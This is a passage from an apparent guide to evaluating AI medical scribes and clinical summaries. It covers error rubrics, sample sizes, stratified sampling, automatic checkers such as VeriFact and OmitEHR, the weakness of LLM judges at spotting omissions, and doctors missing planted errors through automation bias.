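A team should write its rubric, the rules for what counts as an error, before anyone reads a note. The rubric can start from the four classes of error and the definition of a critical error, but it also needs rules for hard cases. For example, a doctor might mention a chest infection and prescribe an antibiotic, and the note might record a bacterial infection. Some raters will call this an addition and others a fair inference.

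Another common dispute is whether a fact in the wrong place counts as an omission. Fox and colleagues looked at 40 omissions that their models had rejected, 10 of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. But a GP who reads only the plan may miss it. The rubric could accept most facts anywhere in the note but require allergies, medicines and follow-up in their proper sections.

Severity levels are easier to apply with examples. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, used a scale from 0 to 5 and published real errors at each level. An electrocardiogram recorded as an echocardiogram got a 2, and an invented instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain got a 4. A local rubric should include published examples like these and errors from the service's own hazard log.

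Two people should then rate each note independently, with the recording or transcript in front of them. Asgari and colleagues gave their doctors a short course, let them start only after they had passed a quiz, and had a senior clinician settle disagreements. Raters should also not know which product or version wrote a note, or whether a person wrote it. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study by the scribe company Suki, labelled the two notes for each visit only "Model 1" and "Model 2". Blinding is imperfect, because AI notes tend to be longer and raters may guess which they are, but it takes little effort and is worth doing.

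The raters need testing too. If the team mixes in some notes with known errors and some that it has already found to be sound, it can calculate the raters' detection and false-alarm rates. This would have helped show whether the clinicians who accepted 45 of 46 items were missing errors.

Many studies instead ask raters to score the whole note for qualities such as thoroughness and organisation, usually with the PDQI-9, a questionnaire for judging doctors' notes. These scores are less useful for a hazard log, because a well-organised note can contain a fatal dose. They can also depend heavily on the rater. Fox and colleagues cite Walker and colleagues (2017), who had raters score 220 emergency-department notes twice and found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two scores, which is close to no agreement.

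### Choosing the test cases

The choice of consultations can change the error rate as much as the choice of product. In the three-scribe audit, 43.4% of the notes from the UK recordings had a confirmed error, compared with 28.3% for the American visits. The researchers also wrote 30 scenarios full of details that scribes tend to get wrong, yet only 18.3% of the notes from these had an error. A likely reason is that people speak more clearly when following a script than in a real conversation, so fewer words are inaudible. Scripted cases are useful because the team knows the right answer, but a service that tests only on scripts will probably underestimate the tool's error rate.

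Selection can also unintentionally remove the difficult cases. Palm and colleagues screened 930 real visits and found only 126 eligible. They had good reasons, since they needed recordings that couldn't identify the patient, but they also excluded visits in other languages and those with very poor sound. A scribe may do well on the remaining visits and still fail with a patient whose speech is slurred after a stroke.

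A local test set should come from the service's own consultations, with patients' agreement, and include the conditions staff expect to cause trouble. These might be telephone calls, strong accents, interpreters, noisy rooms, a relative who answers for the patient, or a clinician who changes their mind mid-sentence. The team should have at least a few dozen recordings for most of these conditions, because one difficult case can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

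Ontario's provincial purchasing agency tested the AI scribes it was considering on two simulated recordings. The scribes from all 20 suppliers it approved made errors in their notes, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made things up, including referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes.

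These are shares of products, so "12 of 20" does not mean that 60% of notes contain a wrong drug. Two recordings are far too few to tell good products from bad ones. A scribe that makes a serious mistake in 30% of its notes has a 49% chance of making none in two recordings.

The scoring weakened the test further. Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, or about 4%, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score at this stage, so a supplier could get zero for it and still win approval. The agency asked suppliers to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results. It also let them process the recordings on their own and send in the notes. They had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes, but a supplier could have run each recording several times and submitted the best version.

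Hospitals and councils can avoid most of this without spending much. They should test the tools themselves on recordings the supplier has never seen, and reject any tool that falls below a minimum accuracy, even if its price is low or its supplier has a local office.

### Comparing AI notes with human notes

Human notes contain errors too, so a service may want to know whether an AI scribe makes its records better or worse. The evidence is mixed. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 blinded raters scored the notes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the clinicians' notes scored higher for every visit. For a patient with back pain, the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to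 Federal Practitioner. Two of the visits included accents, one had background noise and one had speech through a mask. The noise and the mask widened the gap.

Those clinicians wrote from a recording, without the pressure of a clinic, so their notes may be better than the ones a scribe would replace. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation in an outpatient service, compared 18 AI notes with clinicians' own notes of the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher, at 37.06 points out of 40 against 34.6. In Palm and colleagues' study of 97 visits, raters also preferred the AI notes more often, by 47% to 39%.

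But in all three comparisons the AI notes scored lower for accuracy, though only slightly in the two where raters preferred them overall. Palm and colleagues' raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. Raters seem to reward AI notes for being thorough and well organised, which is a real benefit but does not make a wrong dose any safer. In one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, however, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's, but fewer omissions.

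These studies compared unedited drafts. Taylor Anderson, a doctor who has tested scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no research had yet examined the notes that go into the record after clinicians edit them. A service can check this locally by keeping the draft and the edited version of each sampled note and counting the errors in each.

### How many notes to check

A pilot in which nobody finds a critical error is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the true rate is 1%. The chance that 300 notes in a row are free of critical errors is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a clean run of 300 notes rules out rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, and nothing lower. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a clean run is 3 divided by the number of notes:

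| Notes checked, no critical error found | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 25 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hospital that sends 60,000 discharge letters a year could check 300 of them, find no critical errors, and still be sending 600 letters a year that contain one. In one of their best experiments, Asgari and colleagues found no major omissions in 25 notes. This was a great improvement on their earlier attempts, but the true rate could still be more than one note in ten. They had also refined their prompts on simulated consultations from the same collection, so results on new consultations could be worse.

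The rule assumes that the raters catch every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 300 notes rules out rates above 2%, not 1%. The rule also assumes that the notes are independent, so 300 notes from three doctors provide weaker evidence than 300 from thirty.

At ten minutes a note, checking 3,000 notes would take 500 hours. Few GP practices could do this, but a region or a group of hospitals could pool its samples if everyone used the same product, settings and rubric. Software can also do some of the checking. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model fees for their 565 notes, so 3,000 would cost around $2,800. The service would have to send full transcripts to outside companies under proper data agreements, and people would still need to check a sample of what the models flagged and what they passed. The companion study by Fox and colleagues shows that ordinary LLM judges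 are poor at detecting omissions.

Any practical random sample is too small to measure the rarest and most dangerous errors. A team worried that the tool will write weekly methotrexate as daily can test for that error directly, with a hundred cases that all involve weekly methotrexate, rather than wait for it to turn up in 3,000 letters.

### Sampling by risk and patient group

A simple random sample mostly contains routine notes about patients who are easy to understand. If 2% of consultations use an interpreter, a sample of 300 notes will include about six from those consultations. Even if all six are free of errors, the true error rate for interpreted consultations could still be nearly 40%. Such groups are worth checking separately. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study by Morey and colleagues of 710 emergency visits, in which AI notes matched those of human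 scribes for adults but were worse for children.

The solution is to stratify the sample by dividing the notes into groups and sampling each one separately. Some groups should come from the hazard log, such as notes that change a high-risk medicine, and others should cover patients whom the software may misunderstand. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. A note that fits two groups goes into the one further down the table.

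| Group | Share of all notes | Notes checked | With a critical error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Change to a high-risk medicine | 8% | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Interpreter or speech impairment | 2% | 100 | 12 | 12% |

Dividing the 24 errors by the 400 notes gives 6%, which is far too high for the service as a whole, because the team deliberately checked more of the difficult notes. To get the overall rate, it has to weight each group by its share of all notes:

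(0.90 × 2%) + (0.08 × 6%) + (0.02 × 12%) ≈ 2.5%

The overall error rate would help a manager estimate how many errors to expect in a year, but it doesn't show that the risk for a patient who needs an interpreter is 12%, six times that of a routine patient. The team should report each group's rate, and the number of notes it is based on, beside the overall rate.

### Sampling during use and after updates

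A two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024 showed that checking can be quick enough for a working clinic. Thirty-one doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of their own drafts on a form with four questions, which covered omissions, hallucinations, misplaced or misattributed content, and bias. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. Taylor and colleagues report that 19 of the drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that could have done serious harm if left uncorrected. If the sample was typical, the doctors had about 400 such drafts to correct during the pilot.

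The sample may not have been typical, since the doctors were volunteers and most rated fewer notes than the 20 the researchers asked for. They also relied on memory, usually some hours after the visit, so they could have forgotten the same details that the scribe left out. A short form like this is good for regular monitoring, but someone else should occasionally compare a smaller random sample of notes with the recordings, before the supplier deletes them.

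The researchers also measured how much doctors changed the drafts. The median was 9% of words, and doctors changed nothing in about 15% of the notes measured. The amount of editing is a poor measure of accuracy, because an untouched note may be perfect or may have gone unread. But a sudden change is worth investigating. If the share of untouched notes doubles in a month and the sampled error rate has not fallen, the reviewers have probably stopped reading carefully.

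Suppliers can change the software at any time, and the customer may not know. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they tested. A contract should require the supplier to give notice of every change to the model, the prompts or the note templates. A service should also repeat its tests on a fixed schedule, in case the supplier fails to give notice.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of critical errors has doubled from 5% to 10% after an update, a team comparing fresh samples needs about 430 notes from each version. Keeping a fixed set of recordings and playing them through the new version is more efficient, because any difference then comes from the software or from chance. Running the set twice through the old version shows how much the notes vary by chance alone. The supplier should not have these recordings, or it may tune the product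 to them, and the team should add new ones whenever an incident reveals an error that the set would have missed. The service also needs to decide before the first test what error rate would make it stop using the tool, because people are tempted to move the limit once they have seen the result.

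## Checking a summary automatically against its source

A GP can't tell from a practice's overall error rate whether the note on the screen is wrong, but software can compare every summary with its source before anyone signs it. In the studies below, this cost between less than a cent and 45 cents a note. How well it works depends largely on whether the error is something the summary states, such as an invented drug, which can be checked against the source, or something it leaves out, such as an allergy.

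An automatic check has a detection rate, which is the share of summaries with errors that it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of error-free summaries that it flags. A check that flags every summary has a perfect detection rate, so a supplier's detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

### Fixed rules for drugs, doses, allergies and identity

The simplest automatic check is a fixed rule, which is ordinary program code that gives the same answer every time. An identity rule compares the name, date of birth and NHS number on a letter with those on the record it is about to enter, to catch a note pasted into the wrong file. A drug rule checks that every medicine in the summary appears on the patient's medication list or in the transcript, and would have caught the Prozac that nobody had prescribed or discussed. A dose rule compares the amount, unit and frequency,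 and would catch weekly methotrexate written as daily. An allergy rule starts from the record and checks that each listed allergy appears in the letter, so it can catch an omission.

A service can also write rules to catch mistakes it has found in its own notes. For example, a note of a telephone call should not contain a physical examination, and the booking system records which appointments were telephone calls. Two of the three products in the three-scribe audit broke that rule.

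Rules work best when the source has separate coded fields for drugs, doses and allergies. *Dossier: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy* describes a way to extend them to written statements. A language model turns each claim into a database query, and the database returns the matching rows of the patient's record. The language model never receives the clinical record, and a doctor can read the rows without understanding the query.

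Free text is much harder, because a rule that looks for a drug's name will find it even in "stopped ramipril in March". Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, put 1,664 questions to the records of 183 patients under investigation or treatment for breast cancer. Simple text matching got 45.4% of the answers right, and the best language model got 95.3%, though 2.9% of the model's answers contained a clinically significant error. The study tested question answering rather than summary checking, but text matching would have the same difficulty with both.

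More elaborate rules can narrow the gap. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that tests numbers, negation and timing with fixed logic and uses no language model for the verdict. On 3,786 statements from 104 hospital summaries, it had a precision of 0.89 (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and a recall of 0.82 (the share of actual positives that it found). A negation rule could have caught the missing word in "null demyelination" if "null" had been on its list of negating words.

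### Splitting the summary into single claims

A rule is of little use for a sentence such as "the patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock", in which every term may appear in the record and the connection between them may still be false. Claim-by-claim checking deals with such sentences. The system in Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, comes from Stanford and works in four steps:

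1. A language model splits the summary into single claims.
2. It splits all the other notes in the patient's record into single facts, which go into a searchable database.
3. For each claim, search software retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 of them.
4. An LLM judge reads the claim beside those facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

For the intubation claim, the retrieved facts showed that staff had put in the breathing tube for a procedure and taken it out soon afterwards. The judge labelled the claim "not supported". A reviewer could easily have accepted the claim, because the patient did have septic shock.

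The researchers tested VeriFact on accounts of 100 patients' stays at a Boston hospital. Three clinicians labelled each of about 13,000 statements, and the majority label was treated as correct. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reported that, in the version of the study NEJM AI published in December 2025, VeriFact agreed with the majority label 93.2% of the time, while clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. Chung and colleagues had found a very similar result in an earlier version of the study, and suggested from it that the software checks facts better than the average clinician.

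That conclusion is shaky, because the two percentages measure different things. The researchers compared VeriFact with a majority vote, which cancels out many individual slips, but they compared each clinician with another clinician, who also makes slips. Suppose that two clinicians each label 94% of statements correctly, make their mistakes independently, and choose between only two labels. They will agree with each other about 89% of the time:

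0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89

So clinicians who agree with one another 88.5% of the time may individually be about as accurate as VeriFact.

The 93.2% also includes the easy cases. Most claims in an AI-written summary are sound. In Chung and colleagues' example summary, VeriFact found support for 27 of 30 claims. If that is typical, a program that answered "supported" every time would be right about 90% of the time and never catch an error.

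Unsupported claims matter most, but it is uncertain which claims those are. Where at least one of the three clinicians chose "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only about a third of the time, as expected when one objects and the other two do not. In many of these cases, the majority vote probably overruled a clinician who believed they had found an error.

Agreement was also lower for text written by people. In the 2025 version it was at best 67% for summaries by hospital doctors, or 79% if the two negative labels counted as one. Those doctors knew things that were not in the database. The same problem will arise when a clinician edits an AI draft to include something the patient said at the bedside, because the checker will flag a true statement that it cannot find in the record.

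Each step can also fail. In one setup, agreement was 71% when the search retrieved five facts per claim and 89% when it retrieved 50, so a claim can look unsupported because the search missed the evidence. The order of the facts can also change the verdict. In one case, the claim was that a patient became confused after taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The judge rejected it when given seven facts in order of relevance, but accepted it when given the same seven in chronological order. Splitting text into claims can produce nonsense, as when a sentence listing several tests and findings was turned into the claim that a heart scan had ruled out an infection around the eye. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found in *FactEHR* that models differ widely in how well they split clinical notes. Gemini's facts were relevant and correct, while Llama 3 produced fewer and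 less consistent ones.

Even a perfect version of VeriFact would miss every omission, because it checks only the claims in the summary. It also treats everything in the record as true.

### Asking one judge about the whole summary

A cheaper method is to give an LLM judge the source and the summary together and ask for a verdict or a score. Its scores can be similar to those of clinicians. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities, such as accuracy and organisation. The judge's agreement with clinicians was 0.818, where 1 is perfect, and it took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes.

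An AI judge may apply a standard that no clinician would. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, had a model from Mistral score 103 summaries that Anthropic's Claude had written for a cancer-care app. The average score for completeness was 0.86 out of 1, and at least one summary got zero. When the team read the low-scoring summaries, they found that the main fault was not repeating the patient's name after the first sentence. A hospital that relied on the scores alone would have concluded that many summaries lacked important clinical information.

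### The omission study

These judges are weakest at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion to the same team's three-scribe audit, measures this weakness.

To test a judge on omissions, researchers need notes from which a known fact is certainly missing. The team first tried two public collections of consultations with notes by clinicians. Its models detected material differences from the transcript in all 98 usable notes, so none could serve as an answer key. The team instead listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and made copies with a single error each. This produced 500 pairs of a sound and a flawed note. The flawed note lacked one fact in 298 pairs and contained something added or altered in the other 202. Facts were difficult to remove because clinical notes can state the same fact more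 than once, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed inspection.

The researchers then built eight judges, one for each combination of three choices: whether to look only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to answer once or combine eight answers. All eight judges used the same model from OpenAI's GPT family.

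The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the sound version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. For one judge, removing a fact lowered the score in 27% of pairs and left it unchanged in 63%, so the judge's result was 0.27 + 0.63/2 ≈ 0.585.

The table gives results for 495 pairs because the team set five aside. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged a note without a twin to compare it with.

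| What the judge looks for, and how it answers | Paired discrimination, added or altered | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements; yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Unsupported statements; yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Unsupported statements; score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
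| Unsupported statements; score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both; yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both; yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both; score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both; score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight judges scored well on added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) but close to chance on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). The last two columns matter more to a service, because a real note doesn't come with a sound version to compare it against. Two judges flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged about 32% of the sound notes, so their flags are less useful than the first figure suggests. The other six flagged both kinds of note at nearly the same rate.

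The obvious remedies did little. Explicitly telling a separate judge that the company already used to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but that judge flagged 12.1% of sound notes with or without the instruction. Software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the best version produced gains that disappeared on new notes.

Two results qualify this finding. A judge from Google's Gemini family was also worse at catching omissions than additions, but one version flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and less than 4% of sound notes, so a better model can make even a plain judge somewhat useful. The main tests also did not let the judges reason before answering. When one plain judge was allowed to reason, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but it improved on added and altered content too, so the gap did not close.

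### Why listing the facts first helps

When a note omits a drug, the judge has no words to point to, as it would with an invented drug, so the question "is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to examine. The remedy that worked was to split this question into many small ones. The software lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then asks whether the note records each one. A question such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" has a definite answer that a model can look up.

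Giving a judge a list of facts helps it detect omissions, but asking for a separate verdict on each fact helps more. When Fox and colleagues put the list into the judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for separate verdicts raised it to 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the total improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest.

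The reason is the same one that makes average harm scores misleading. A consultation in this study yielded about 38 facts, so one missing fact hardly changes the average. The sound notes scored 95.3% for coverage of the listed facts, and the notes with an omission scored 92.9%. These scores are too close for a threshold between them to separate the notes well, but a rule that flags a note if any critical fact is absent can catch a single omission.

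### Two detectors that partly work

Fox and colleagues' two final detectors use this approach. The fact-list pipeline uses separate calls to language models to list the facts without seeing the note, discard weak ones, grade the rest for severity and look for each in the note. It flags the note if a critical fact is missing. The single-prompt detector uses a single call to a model that can reason before answering to list the facts, check them and score the note out of 10. It flags the note if the score is below 10 in at least two of three runs.

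| | Fact-list pipeline | Single-prompt detector |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | about $0.05 a run |
| What the reviewer sees | The missing fact, its severity and the passage in the transcript | A score below 10 |

Both detectors do much better than the eight plain judges, but the better one still misses nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Both also fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single-prompt detector flagged four. This kind of omission loses the least information, but the remaining mention is usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader may not look.

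The researchers also ran both detectors on 261 notes from the three-scribe audit. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others. The single-prompt detector flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions that the audit missed or excluded as too minor, but a tool that flags a fifth or more of apparently sound notes is hard to use in practice. Setting a new threshold on these notes reduced the single-prompt detector's detection rate to 32.2% and its false-alarm rate to 5.2%. The researchers did not reset the pipeline's threshold. A service would have to set its own threshold using a sample of its own notes that people had already checked.

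The pipeline was better at explaining its flags than at avoiding false alarms. For 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, its explanation identified the fact that the audit had confirmed was missing.

The evidence comes mostly from Composo, the researchers' own company. One co-author, a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed. Without knowing which had given which verdict, the physician sided with the pipeline every time. No outside clinician has yet judged the detectors' output.

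### OmitEHR and the problem of long records

A consultation yields a few dozen facts, and most of the important ones belong in the note. In the next study, the records of a hospital stay ran to about 580 sentences, most of which do not belong in a discharge summary. Reporting every fact missing from the summary would overwhelm the reviewer, so the software needs a way to pick out the important ones.

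In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) took that idea from what doctors had written in the past. They trained a model on 5,000 admissions to one hospital for which clinicians had written the summaries, mostly before language models were widely used. The model learned to predict which sentences in the record a clinician would reflect in the summary. For a new patient, it ranks all the sentences in the record and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and the software reports those it doesn't cover as possible omissions.

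This takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model rate the importance of every sentence. It also gave better candidates. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each method for 25 admissions, without knowing which method had produced them:

| | OmitEHR | Language model rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
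| Candidates that both clinicians confirmed | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |
| Admissions with at least one candidate that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The last row suggests that nearly every AI-written summary of a hospital stay leaves out something that two doctors would want in it. But the other rows show that doctors often disagree about this. Of the 141 candidates that at least one doctor confirmed, 70 had the support of only one. Both doctors rejected the other 109 candidates, so a reviewer who checks ten per patient should expect to dismiss at least four or five.

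The true share of useful candidates could be even lower. The test, like the three-scribe audit, included no deliberately false candidates. Each candidate came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have made the candidate more persuasive.

The study did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR misses, but the top 100 sentences included only about 52% of those the study had labelled as reflected in the clinicians' summaries. Many of the rest will repeat facts already in the top 100, but a fact that appears only once, in the sentence ranked 101st, goes unchecked. Because OmitEHR learns from old summaries, it will also learn to overlook what they tend to leave out. If doctors at a hospital seldom recorded which test results were pending, OmitEHR would probably rank sentences about pending results low, even for a biopsy.

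### What the flags mean for staff

A false-alarm rate of 2.7% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on how many sound notes there are. Suppose that a service produces 10,000 notes and that 500 of them, or 5%, have an omission. The fact-list pipeline would raise these flags:

- Right: 500 × 24.6% = 123
- Wrong: 9,500 × 2.7% ≈ 257
- Total: about 380, of which 32% are right

Because there are 19 times as many sound notes as flawed ones, two out of three flags would be wrong even though the pipeline rarely flags a sound note. Staff who keep seeing wrong flags may start to dismiss the right ones.

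The other 377 omissions would be among the 9,620 unflagged notes, so about 3.9% of those notes would have an omission, compared with 5% of all notes before the check. This reduction is so small that a reviewer has almost no reason to read an unflagged note less carefully, so the pipeline can supplement a human check but not replace it.

The single-prompt detector would find more omissions, about 185, but it would raise about 774 flags, and only 24% of them would be right. Its flags would also take longer to check. If looking up a named fact takes one minute, the pipeline's 380 flags need a little over six hours, or three minutes for each omission found. If checking a score below 10 takes ten minutes of rereading the note against the transcript, 774 flags need 129 hours, or 42 minutes for each omission found. These times are guesses, but the gap is so wide that the pipeline could well be the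 better choice, despite its lower detection rate and higher price.

These totals are also uncertain. The 2.7% comes from three false alarms among 112 sound notes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 7.6%, which would mean about 90 to 720 wrong flags. If the pipeline performed as it did on real scribe notes before any adjustment, it would raise nearly 2,400 flags, of which about 11% would be right.

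The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common omissions are. About four in five of the pipeline's flags would be correct if 30% of notes had an omission, but only about one in twelve would be if 1% did. A service should therefore estimate its own omission rate from a sample before deciding whether a detector is worth having.

### Choosing a check for each kind of error

| Error | Most suitable check | Main weakness |
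|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient, or a drug, dose or allergy that conflicts with a coded record | Fixed rule | Struggles with free text, such as a drug that the patient has stopped taking |
| Invented or distorted statement | Claim-by-claim checking | Flags true statements that are not in the record |
| Fact missing from a consultation note | Listing the facts and looking for each | Still misses most omissions |
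| Fact missing from the summary of a long record | Ranking by importance, as in OmitEHR | Nobody knows what share it misses |
| General decline in quality after a software update | LLM judge of the whole summary | Close to chance on omissions |

A check that is good at finding omissions can be poor at finding additions, because a note can cover every fact on the list and also contain a false diagnosis. When Fox and colleagues used the pipeline's coverage score on notes with added or altered content, its paired discrimination was 0.661, lower than that of any of the eight plain judges. The single-prompt detector reached 0.978 on the same task, but its output doesn't show the reviewer what is wrong. A service that uses the pipeline also needs a claim checker, and each will add false alarms.

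For records with fixed fields, a small language model can check whether each field appears in the summary, using very little computing power. Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber used this method on summaries of menstrual-health data and warn that it can count a valid paraphrase as an omission (*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, 2026). The method is therefore safer for allergies and doses, where the wording should hardly vary, than for symptoms.

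A check must examine each section separately to catch facts that are in the wrong one. Fox and colleagues propose scoring each part of the note on its own but have not tested the idea. A simple rule already covers the most important case by requiring every allergy on the record to appear under the letter's allergy heading.

### Checkers that share the writer's mistakes

A second model is useful as a checker only if it detects the first model's errors. Models from the same family are trained on much the same text, so they tend to treat the same false sentences as plausible. For example, a model may add a physical examination to the note of a telephone call because most notes contain one, and a checker from the same family may accept it for the same reason.

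Suppose that 5% of notes contain an invented statement. A checker that catches 80% of these errors leaves 1% of notes with one. If the checker shares half of the AI writer's misreadings and catches 80% of the rest, it leaves 3%. A supplier who tests the checker on errors planted by hand would not see the difference, because those are not the errors the AI writer makes.

The 2025 version of VeriFact used one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write the summaries, split them into claims and judge those claims. The researchers later added Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek judges from other developers (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*). The DeepSeek judges were versions of Llama with further training, so a judge with a different company's name can still belong to the same model family as the model that wrote the summaries.

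A checker from another model family is still the better choice. The two companies' models in the three-scribe audit disagreed about many errors, which suggests that they miss different things. But using another family doesn't help with weaknesses that all the families share. The GPT and Gemini judges both did much worse on omissions than on additions, and a Mistral judge marked down Claude's summaries for a fault that no clinician would mind. Fixed rules don't have these weaknesses, so they are worth keeping for drugs, doses and allergies even when a much more capable checker is available.

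Buyers should ask the supplier which model writes the summaries and which one checks them, and the contract should require the supplier to tell them when either changes. Otherwise, after an update, the same model could end up writing and checking the summaries without the buyer knowing.

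## Human review: what reviewers catch and how to arrange it

After the automatic checks, a clinician or social worker still has to approve the summary, and services rely on that person to catch what the software missed. Biro and colleagues tested this kind of checking in a 2025 study, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and on average the doctors missed two-thirds of them.

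### What the doctors sent

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors planted in draft replies, and only one doctor caught them all. The errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on Covid vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) for a stomach bug. Yet 90% of the doctors said afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% thought them safe to use.

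Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. An edit is weak evidence that someone checked the note properly.

The result may not apply to summaries. Most of the planted errors took medical knowledge to spot, whereas a reviewer of a summary mostly has to check whether it matches what people said or recorded. The doctors also knew that no real patient would receive the replies, which may have made them less careful. But more than one draft in five contained an error, which should have kept them more alert than a tool that is nearly always right would. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots, clinicians used few such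 drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used before sending.

Doctors in this study caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors, so Fox and colleagues suggest that the failure to spot omissions that they measured is a weakness of LLM judges rather than of reviewers in general. Four errors are too few to settle this. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, concludes from several simulation studies that people may also find omissions particularly hard to spot.

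### Trials of doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias probably explains part of these results, and researchers have measured it by deliberately giving doctors faulty advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

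Doctors who had the sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who had the faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the sound recommendations and 76.1% with the faulty ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

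These averages cover all six cases. If the group given faulty advice did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, it must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

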